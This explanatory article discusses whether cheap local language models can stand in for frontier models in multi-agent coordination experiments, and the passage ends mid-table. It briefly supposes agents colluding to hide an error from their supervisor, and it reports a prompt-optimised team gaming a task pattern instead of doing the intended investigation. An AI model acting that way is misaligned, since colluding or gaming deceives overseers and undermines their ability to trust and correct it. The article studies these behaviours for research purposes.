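# Cheap Local Models as Stand-ins for Frontier Models in Multi-Agent Experiments: What Transfers and What Does Not

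## What does it mean for a cheap model to stand in for a frontier model?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The program around it, called the harness, sends the model a description of the situation. The model's reply may include a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, look something up or send a message. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the loop. In a multi-agent experiment, a researcher puts several agents into one task or simulated world and changes a single feature, such as whether the agents may talk to each other or who gives the orders. The treatment effect is the measured difference between how the group does with the change and without it.

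*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a test bed set in a survival world where a team of agents explores, mines, crafts, trades and fights. Some tasks earn a reward only if two or more agents act at the same moment or hand over within a short window. At each step, every agent receives the rules, its local surroundings, its teammates' messages and its own last eight observations and actions, and must answer with exactly one valid action.

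Researchers often want to know how frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, behave. In December 2026 these are closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which outsiders can use only by sending paid requests to a company's servers through an API (application programming interface). To save money, a researcher may run the experiment on a cheaper model and use the results to draw conclusions about the frontier model. The frontier model is then called the target model, and the cheaper one is called the stand-in. A finding transfers if it also holds for the target.

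### Why these experiments need so many calls

The number of model calls is a product:

calls = agents × rounds × conditions × repetitions

Four agents that each act once per round for 25 rounds make 100 calls per run. Testing six conditions (a message channel on or off, under three ways of dividing the work) with 50 runs each takes 30,000 calls. Distinguishing a team success rate of 20% from one of 30%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes about 290 runs per condition, or 174,000 calls in total. Prompts usually lengthen as messages accumulate, so later calls cost more. A bug found during analysis can mean rerunning the whole experiment.

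Real experiments can be larger still. An ALEM episode can last 10,000 steps, with a new prompt for each agent at each step. Tessera and colleagues evaluated 13 models at three difficulty settings. They ran each open-weight model with 20 random seeds per setting, but each closed model, including the frontier models of the day, with only 10 "due to API costs".

### Local models, rented models and the distance to the frontier

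An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, though not everyone has the hardware to run it. The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Quantisation, which stores parameters at lower precision to save memory, reduces this to about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. 问舟 (2026) gives these figures in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese news site IThome, and warns that they make the model too large for a consumer machine. A laboratory without a server cluster therefore rents Kimi from a hosting company, much as it would rent a closed model. A local model is an open-weight model small enough to run on the researcher's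 own hardware. For example, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, has 15 billion parameters and would take up roughly 7.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, built to track capability over time on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. The companies that sell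 closed models may also have had stronger models in private before they released them.

The three-month estimate is favorable to open models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its other main measure, the Intelligence Index, so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The revision also changed the tasks, so we can't attribute the whole increase to developers training towards public tests. But *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, also found a longer lag on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

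The lag also depends on the kind of task. The research group Epoch AI put the general lag at four months in May 2026, while its *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in the summer of 2026 that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow exercises, but only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long ones. That is a bad sign for multi-agent work, where tasks tend to run long. Kimi K3.1 Pro can look level with the frontier or well behind it, depending on the measure. According to 问舟, it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but came only thirteenth in Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with agents.

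All of this concerns models that few researchers can run themselves, and models small enough to run locally are much further behind the frontier. In an article of 2 December 2026 on OpenBMB's new model, Artificial Analysis scored MiniCPM5 at 11 on the Intelligence Index, K2 Horizon MoVA 36B at 14 and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B at 6. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a single gaming GPU matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the practical lag might be longer, since small models are more likely to owe their scores to tuning for particular benchmarks. That estimate is sixteen months old, and index points do not convert into months, so it is unclear how many months local models now trail by. But the three-month lag is the wrong figure to cite as justification for running a 15-billion-parameter model.

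General indices also don't measure teamwork. On ALEM's hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a frontier model of spring 2026, earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks but 4.2% of the reward for coordination. Tessera and colleagues found that Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a far smaller open-weight model from Google, coordinated better.

### Reasons other than price

When a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat experiments that used it. A researcher who used a local model and kept a copy of the weights can rerun the experiment years later, provided the software that serves the model has not changed.

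Open weights also give access to activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer, while an API usually returns only text. If an agent ignores a teammate's warning, a researcher can check whether the activations contain any trace of the warning at the moment of decision.

Researchers can also train open-weight models themselves. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, to teach agents by imitation to look for hazards and pass on warnings. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, but it is limited and on their own terms. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full recipe for its training data. A researcher can rerun and retrain such a model but will struggle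 to trace a behaviour back to the data behind it.

These advantages apply only to the stand-in, though. Activations from a 15-billion-parameter model are evidence about that model, and outsiders cannot inspect a closed target model's activations to compare them.

### Five respects in which a finding can transfer

In a hypothetical experiment, four agents repair a piece of software together. Each is responsible for one part, and the team succeeds if the whole program passes its tests. The treatment is a channel for sending messages, which raises the team's true success rate from 20% to 30% with the stand-in and from 60% to 62% with the target.

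| Respect | What has to match | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | The success rate in each condition | No: 20% and 30% against 60% and 62% |
| Ranking of conditions | The order of the conditions from best to worst | Yes: the channel comes out ahead in both |
| Direction of the treatment effect | The sign of the change | Yes: upwards in both |
| Size of the treatment effect | The amount of the change | No: 10 points against 2 |
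| Mechanism | The reason for the change | Unknown: the rates alone cannot settle it |

With only two conditions, ranking and direction are equivalent, but with a third they can differ. Suppose a coordinator who assigns the work brings the stand-in's teams to 25% and the target's teams to 70%. Both treatments help in both models, so both directions transfer. But the channel helps the stand-in more and the coordinator helps the target more, so a researcher who relied on the stand-in's results to choose between them would pick the wrong treatment for the target.

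Whether an effect's size transfers depends on the scale used to measure it. The channel removes 10 of the stand-in's 80 failures per hundred runs (12.5%) and 2 of the target's 40 (5%), so the effect is smaller on the target both in percentage points and as a share of failures removed. If the target's success rate had gone from 60% to 65%, the gain would have been half as large as the stand-in's in percentage points but equal as a share of failures removed. Anyone claiming that size transfers therefore has to name the scale, preferably before the target's results are in.

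If the two models' levels match in every condition, the ranking, direction and size match too. But all three can match when the levels differ, as when one model rises from 20% to 30% and the other rises the same 10 points from 60% to 70%.

Agreement on mechanism does not follow from any of the others. In the invented case, the stand-in's agents might overwrite each other's files, and messages might prevent that. The target's agents might already check a file before editing it, and gain their 2 points from an occasional hint about an ambiguous requirement. Messages would then help both models for unrelated reasons, and a change to the file system that prevented overwriting would remove the stand-in's gain but not the target's.

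Malenfant reports a case in which agents succeeded in an unintended way. In the game, each agent has to pick an option, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a chance at a reward of its own, and it can then post a warning. The team succeeds if every agent ends up with the best safe option. GEPA, an automatic method for rewriting prompts, raised the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which agents paid to investigate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these cases was always the one with the highest visible value, and the new prompt exploited that pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern but kept the prompt, success fell to 12.5% under one change and to zero under another. A comparison of the original success rates alone would have shown a perfect match between this model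 and one that reached 100% by investigating.

The target also needs to be identified by name and date, because frontier models behave differently from one another. In a version of the game with scripted partners, Claude Opus 4.8 paid to investigate in 46.3% of the decisions where doing so would leave it worse off. Claude Fable 5, from the same company, did so in 97.9%.

### What the stand-in is for

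How much has to transfer depends on what the stand-in is used for. Debugging the harness requires almost no transfer, because code that delivers a message to the wrong agent will do so whichever model wrote the message. The stand-in does have to exercise the same code, though, and a weak model may not. If its teams always fail by round 5, they never reach a bug in round 20.

Searching for hypotheses requires more of the stand-in. Its effects must predict the direction of effects in the target better than chance, though not their size. A false lead wastes one batch of frontier runs, but a missed lead is worse because nobody notices it. If the stand-in's teams nearly always fail for other reasons, a useful treatment makes no visible difference (a floor effect), and the researcher drops an idea that would have worked in the target.

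One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. If four copies of a local model agree to hide an error from their supervisor, then agents running on that model can do this, whether or not the result transfers to other models. But such a case is usually interesting for what it suggests about stronger models, and it is only a valid warning about them if the mechanism transfers. The behaviour must come from something the target model shares, such as an incentive in the task, and not from the small model losing track of who the supervisor was. The frequency doesn't have to match. This requirement is stricter than the one for a hypothesis, because a hypothesis is later tested on the target, while a demonstration is often the only evidence offered.

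Using a cheap model to estimate what a frontier model does requires the most to transfer. The direction and size of the effect have to match, and so does the level if the estimate is a rate. The mechanism matters too, because a shared mechanism is the reason to expect a match in conditions that nobody has run on the frontier model. The invented channel experiment would be good enough for debugging and generating hypotheses, but it would badly mislead a company that wanted to know whether messages between its agents are worth their cost. The company would expect ten extra successes in every hundred runs and get two.

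## How capable must a stand-in be for a coordination experiment to work?

In the invented channel experiment, the stand-in exaggerated the benefit of messages. A floor effect does the opposite and hides the benefit.

### A worked example of a floor effect

Suppose a task has 20 routine steps, such as opening the right file, and one coordination step, where two agents must act on a shared plan. The team succeeds only if all 21 steps go right. The target gets each routine step right with probability 0.99, the stand-in with probability 0.85. A treatment raises the chance of success at the coordination step from 0.5 to 0.8 in both models. If the steps succeed or fail independently of each other, then

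team success = rⁿ × c

where r is the reliability per routine step, n the number of routine steps and c the chance of success at the coordination step.

The target completes the routine part in 82% of runs (0.99²⁰), so the treatment raises its team success rate from 40.9% to 65.4%. The stand-in completes it in only 3.9% of runs, so the same treatment raises its rate from 1.9% to 3.1%. The gain is 24.5 percentage points for the target and 1.2 for the stand-in, although the success rate grows by a factor of 1.6 in both.

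The ratio transfers perfectly here, but a researcher with only the stand-in could not measure it. Fifty runs per condition would yield about one success without the treatment and one or two with it. The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reliability per routine step | Success without treatment | Success with treatment | Gain in points | Runs needed per condition |
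|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (target) | 40.9% | 65.4% | 24.5 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 17.9% | 28.7% | 10.8 | 240 |
| 0.90 | 6.1% | 9.7% | 3.6 | 850 |
| 0.85 (stand-in) | 1.9% | 3.1% | 1.2 | 2,850 |

At 0.85, the stand-in needs almost fifty times as many runs as the target, which can eat up the whole saving.

The reliability a stand-in needs also depends on the length of the task. To show at least half of the target's gain in points on a task with n routine steps, the stand-in's reliability must be at least 2^(−1/n) times the target's. For a target with a reliability of 0.99, the minimum is 0.956 with 20 steps and 0.983 with 100. A model that is reliable enough for a short task can therefore be too unreliable for a long one, even if the coordination step is the same.

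This arithmetic is only a guide because it assumes constant, independent accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumption but finds that real models' accuracy varies over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. Accuracy that declines during the task would worsen the floor effect, while self-correction would reduce it.

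### Separate scores for routine work and coordination

Real tasks rarely let us measure r and c separately. ALEM, the survival-world benchmark, comes closer than most because it has one score for ordinary tasks and another for coordination tasks. Tessera and colleagues put three copies of one model into each world, as a forager, a miner and a warrior. The team can earn up to 217 points for ordinary achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, and up to 159 for coordination, such as mining a block that breaks only when agents hit it at the same time. Each score is expressed as a percentage of its maximum.

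The difficulty setting changes how hard joint tasks are to carry out, but not the map or the number of joint tasks. From Easy to Hard, the time limit for a handover falls from 9–17 steps to 3–6, more tasks require all three agents, and an agent's chance of success at another's specialist job drops from 70% to 10%.

| Team | Ordinary tasks, Hard | Coordination, Easy | Coordination, Medium | Coordination, Hard |
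|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 18.0% | 23.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3% | 8.6% | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.6% | 7.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
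| Agents trained in ALEM for 100 million steps | 12.2% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 5.6% |
| Scripted team with full information | 7.3% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 17.0% |

Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored higher than GPT-5.4 on coordination, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (7.7–11.3% against 2.0–6.6%). It did so even though it scored half as high as GPT-5.4 on ordinary tasks and the harness could read only 62% of its actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other frontier model, led the language models on both scores, so these results don't show that frontier models in general coordinate badly. Both frontier models date from early 2026, and Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

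Size is also a poor guide. Among the Qwen3.5 models, coordination on Hard was 5.0% at 9 billion parameters, 8.1% at 27 billion, 5.3% at 35 billion and 8.3% at 122 billion. Llama-3.3-70B scored below the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. Some reversals, such as the one between the two larger Gemmas, are within the margin of error. The scores don't follow the number of parameters a model uses for each token (the figure after the "A" in some names) either. Still, the two weakest coordinators on Hard were both small models, and Llama-3.1-8B scored almost nothing at any setting, so no experiment on coordination in ALEM could work with it.

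The difficulty setting shows a floor effect on a larger scale. Scores for the trained agents and the scripted team dropped as the constraints tightened, which confirms that the setting works as intended. But the 13 language models' average total score stayed at about 6% at every difficulty. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too unreliably for the setting to matter, since few get past the basic achievements at any difficulty. A researcher who used Qwen3.6-27B to study the effect of deadlines would have seen coordination rise from 4.7% on Easy to 7.2% on Hard, and might have concluded that short deadlines do no harm. Gemini's coordination score didn't fall steadily either, so even the best language model of the time may have been too weak for this experiment. Much higher scores were possible, since three of the researchers, playing as a team on Hard, reached a total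 of 22.1% within 455 of the 10,000 steps.

ALEM also offers a small test of transfer, because Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the harness for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4-31B. Without messages, Gemini's coordination on Hard fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Gemini's drop was much larger in points (12.2 against 5.0), but the two were closer as a share of the original score (70% against 57%). Without the private scratchpad, Gemini fell to 13.1% but Gemma only to 8.6%. A likely reason is that Gemma's notes mostly restated the current situation, and only 32% of them contained an ordered plan, against 69% of Gemini's. Gemini's drop to 13.1% may be partly chance, since it rests on ten runs and lies only just below the confidence interval of its normal score. If the drop is real, Gemma was capable enough to reveal the value of messages but not of notes, because a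 stand-in has to be able to use what the treatment provides.

### Models that solve a maze alone and fail in pairs

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ability a model loses when it has to work with a copy of itself. It tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. A model working alone received either the whole map or two copies that had different cells hidden but together showed the whole maze. In pairs, each agent got one of the two incomplete copies. The agents talked freely for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. A third model extracted the route from the transcript, and a program checked it against the maze.

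The researchers chose a maze size that most models could solve alone, and half were nearly perfect when given the whole map. Almost all did worse in pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 reached the goal in 97% of mazes, two copies of GPT-5-nano in 5% and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini in 1%. In one transcript, the problem was that both agents wrote coordinates such as (1,2), but one meant row then column and the other meant column then row.

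Davidson and colleagues say that distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model, lose the most performance when they work in pairs. This matters for stand-ins because many small models are distilled, but the evidence is suggestive at best. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are distilled, and their pairs succeeded in 67% and 64% of mazes. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 are not, and their pairs succeeded in 23% and 13%, though the grading program misread some of Claude's runs. Grok-3-mini, which xAI reportedly built as a small model without distillation, reached 82%, far above the larger Grok-3. Distilled models are also usually smaller, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

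The choice of measure decides how bad the floor looks. Besides success, the study reports average progress towards the goal:

progress = (a − b) / a

where a is the shortest distance from start to goal and b is the distance still left at the last valid position. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini almost never finished, but their average progress was 0.39. A treatment that helped them a little could show up in that number and remain invisible in the success rate.

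The order of speaking also mattered. When OpenAI's o3 opened the conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, average progress was 0.77 and the success rate was 52%, compared with 0.62 and 31% when GPT-4.1-mini opened. In the paper's example, o3's first message set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1-mini's first message only explained the symbols. When the weaker model went first, o3 partly copied its style and stopped trying to put the whole map together. In a further test, o3 wrote the opening message and then a copy of the weak model replaced it. That one message improved the weak pairs substantially.

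So these pairs fail largely at agreeing on how to describe the maze. This creates a risk opposite to the floor effect, because a stand-in that lacks a skill can make a substitute for that skill look far more useful than it would be to the target model. For example, giving every pair a shared coordinate system would probably help GPT-4.1-mini a great deal, but it could hardly help GPT-5, whose pairs already succeed 97% of the time.

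### A guessing game without messages

The task in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) involves almost no routine work. Ten copies of a model each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. If all ten respond the same way, they lower and raise their guesses together and the sum swings back and forth past the target, so they have to develop different ways of responding to succeed.

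Riedl compared three prompts: a plain one, one that gave each agent a persona, and one that added an instruction to think about what the others might guess. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, and four other models then played about 100 games per prompt. Their groups succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
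| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Most groups of the 8-billion-parameter Llama never stopped oscillating. Personas raised its success by only three games in a hundred, which is well within chance, so nobody could have predicted Gemini's 15-point gain from it, even though the ratios were similar (1.27 for Llama and 1.25 for Gemini), as in the worked example. With the instruction to think about others, success fell in the small Llama and rose in the large one, but neither change is clear at this sample size.

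Riedl was mainly interested in whether a group behaves as more than a collection of individuals. One of the tests computes

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A positive S means that the group's total predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses do when added up. Pooled over all games, this test found no such effect in Llama-3.1-8B and a significant one in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3. For Gemini the pooled result was also negative, but a bias-corrected version found the effect under both persona prompts. A simpler test on pairs of agents was positive for every model, including the smallest. The success rates therefore separate the small Llama from the others more cleanly than the measures of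 group behaviour do.

Qwen3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, had a different problem. In this game the chain often didn't end. It would establish that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, with no whole number between them, then go back to the instructions and start over. Some chains didn't account for the other agents having changed their guesses in the meantime. Others did, but never settled on what to assume about those agents. Riedl added one line to the prompt, telling the agent to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once. The rates in the table come from runs with this line, and they are close to those of Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini. A researcher who rejected Qwen3 after the first few runs would have mistaken a failure to stop for a lack of ability, so it's worth reading a handful of transcripts before deciding that a stand-in is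 too weak.

### What a solo benchmark score says

Researchers usually choose a stand-in by its scores on single-agent benchmarks. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 235 billion parameters. Among Qwen models of about 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on single-agent tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 23% in the first generation to 64% in the third, while accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs and feelings rose from 44% to 55%. On questions about joint planning, models of this size stayed between 20% and 35% up to Qwen2.5.

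Models that do better alone tend to plan better with others, but models with solo accuracies between 60% and 80% differed widely in joint planning. The planning test consists of 198 written questions about coordination games, so it measures whether a model can pick a good joint move but not whether it can keep up a collaboration.

Studies in which models actually interact find an even looser connection between capability and success. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of a model had to share information over 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Across eight models, general capability and team performance had a correlation of 0.16. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation can't establish that capability is irrelevant, but o3's result does show that a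 more capable model can do worse. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of a model choose moves in one-shot games without talking, and scale did not predict success there either.

A model's rank also changes from one coordination task to the next. GPT-5-nano, which scored 5% in the paired mazes, did very well in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026). Four agents shared a data store, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. At least one agent read an entry written by another in all 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, in 45 of 49 with GPT-5-nano and in only 26 of 49 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. In *CRAFT* (2026), where agents with partial views direct a builder, an 8-billion-parameter Llama was among the models that performed well, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed worse than most open-weight models.

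A solo score is therefore useful for ruling models out. If a model can't do the routine steps of the planned task alone, its teams will almost certainly score at or near the minimum. The most informative solo test uses those same steps at their full length, because a small shortfall per step grows with every repetition. Passing this test is little evidence that a model can handle the coordination step, so the researcher has to run a team to find out.

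### Measuring the stages separately

One remedy for a floor effect is to record how far each run gets and compare conditions only at the coordination step. In the worked example, about 36 runs per condition must reach that step to distinguish success rates of 0.5 and 0.8. Only 3.9% of the stand-in's runs reach it, so about 920 must be started per condition, roughly a third of the 2,850 needed to compare overall success. If a script carries out the 20 routine steps and the agents take over at the coordination step, about 36 runs per condition are enough.

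*Silo-Bench* (2026) isolates the cost of coordination by comparison with a single agent that receives all the information:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team success rate / single-agent success rate)

Teams of two already lost 15–49% of what one agent achieved, and teams of 50 lost 80–100% on the harder tasks. If a single agent in the worked example did only the routine steps, the loss would be 50% without the treatment and 20% with it, in both models. Measuring loss relative to a single agent removes the difference in routine skill, but not the noise. For the stand-in, the calculation divides one tiny rate by another, so it still takes a great many runs.

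A script can also replace one of the partners. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that could not do the task from agents that withheld information. Malenfant recorded team success and how often agents paid to investigate as separate measures, which served a similar purpose.

All of this assumes that the stages can be separated. Runs that survive 20 routine steps may have had easy starting conditions, so the comparison at the final step may not hold for the other runs. The treatment can also affect both stages at once. In ALEM, Gemma-4-31B had a coordination score of 0.7% on Hard when its prompt explained only the general game. With the rules for joint actions and cues about nearby joint tasks, that score rose to 8.8%, but the score for ordinary tasks fell from 10.1% to 7.3%. Reporting only the coordination score would hide this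 possible side effect. ALEM's two scores are also not independent, because agents must gather wood and stone before they can build a shelter together. No language model except Gemini 3.1 Pro earned more than 2% of the reward for joint construction, and part of this apparent failure to coordinate is due to poor routine work.

### Making the task easier for the stand-in

The other remedy is to simplify the stand-in's task until its success rate without the treatment equals the target's. In the worked example, this means cutting the 20 routine steps to one. The stand-in then succeeds in 42.5% of runs without the treatment and 68% with it, a gain of 25.5 points, which is close to the target's 24.5.

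It works because the simplification changed only the routine steps. Suppose the researcher instead cuts the routine steps to four and adds hints that raise the stand-in's success rate at the coordination step to 0.783. Its baseline is now 40.9%, the same as the target's, but a treatment that brings the coordination step to 0.8 produces a measured gain of only 0.9 points. Equal baselines don't guarantee equal room for improvement, so the success rates have to match at each stage and not just overall. Making the task too easy also causes the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, in which a team adds little because the agents nearly always succeed anyway.

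Models that can do a task alone may still fail at it in pairs. In the maze study, Davidson and colleagues picked a maze size that most models could solve alone, but success in pairs still ranged from about zero to 97%. Smaller mazes would shorten the route, but two agents can confuse rows and columns in a maze of any size. Experimenters need to simplify the part of the task where the stand-in fails for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

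Rewording a task to make it simpler can itself change how a model behaves. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on a small signalling game and reworded versions of it. Changes in wording shifted the choices of open-weight models such as Qwen3-14B, and relabelling in German made the shift larger for that model. The study also concludes that success in simplified environments is necessary but not sufficient for coordination in real ones. If a stand-in responds to a treatment in the simplified version, this therefore shows only that the effect can occur in that version.

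Matching also costs money, because the researcher needs the target's baseline. Estimating a rate of about 41% to within 10 points takes about 95 runs on the target, all without the treatment. The complete experiment on the target in the worked example takes about 120 runs, so when the effect is that large, it is simpler to skip the stand-in. Matching is worthwhile when the effects are small or when one baseline serves many treatments. Even then, the researcher should first script the routine work, leave the coordination step unchanged and measure how often the stand-in completes it. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, as the pairs of GPT-4.1-mini did, the experiment needs a different model.

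## Do conclusions about how to organise a team of agents carry over?

A researcher who uses a stand-in may choose the wrong team structure, even if the stand-in can handle the coordination step. The choice may be between a team with a coordinator and a team of equals, or between any team and a single agent. The largest study of this choice ran weaker and stronger models from the same companies through the same experiments, so it is close to a test of stand-ins.

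### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and the harness joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: a coordinator hands out work to three agents and checks what they return. The three don't talk to each other.
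- Decentralised: three agents debate the task over several rounds to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: a coordinator hands out the work, and the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

They tested three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). All nine are closed, so the study compares models of different capability within each family but doesn't test local models. All are more than a year old. They ran the nine models in five structures on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations. Two more benchmarks, run without Sonnet 3.7 because Anthropic had retired it, brought the total to 260.

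Every configuration had the same prompts and tools, and each team had to divide among its members the same compute that a single agent got, so that it couldn't win just by doing more work. It is unclear how closely the budgets matched, because the appendix lists a limit of ten steps for a single agent but limits totalling 45 for the three workers in a centralised team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
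|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
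| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralised, 27.8% |

These figures are averages over the models. Financial questions split easily, since one agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, and splitting the work creates unnecessary tasks. For example, one centralised team had one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see.

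### What the regression predicts

Kim and colleagues summarised their data with a regression, an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from a weighted sum of its properties. These include the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, a single agent's success rate on the task (the baseline) and measures of coordination such as the number of extra turns. Some terms multiply two properties, so the effect of adding agents can depend on how well a single agent already does.

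They tested the equation by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and predicting the success rates of the remaining fifth. The cross-validated R² was 0.373, so the equation accounted for about 37% of the variation in the success rates left out of the fit. A much simpler version, with only capability, tools and number of agents, reached 0.360.

The equation did better at choosing a structure. It identified the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for random guessing and 54% for a version based on capability alone. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post about the earlier version with 180 configurations, Kim and Liu (2026) call the held-out configurations "unseen tasks". That is too generous, because they came from the same models and benchmarks as the rest. Kim and colleagues also applied the equation to three new models,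 GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three and was wrong each time.

The best-known result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It comes from two terms:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the baseline, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%, and negative above that.

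The threshold is much less precise than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the crossover anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number has a p-value of 0.004 if the 260 configurations are treated as independent, but 0.105 when the analysis accounts for the fact that they come from only six benchmarks.

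Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the term for the baseline on its own stays significant. But that term is positive, which indicates only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. A related term does remain significant (p = 0.030), and it indicates that structures that let errors spread do worse where the baseline is high. So saturation has some support as a tendency, but 45% is a poor cut-off for deciding whether a particular experiment is safe.

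### How a team benefit turns into a loss

The results on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, show how saturation can affect a stand-in. The table gives a single agent's success rate and how many percentage points higher or lower each kind of team scored. Each success rate in this selection is based on only 20 tasks, so one task changes the rate by five points.

| Model | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid | Independent |
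|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 5% | +30 | +30 | +25 | +20 |
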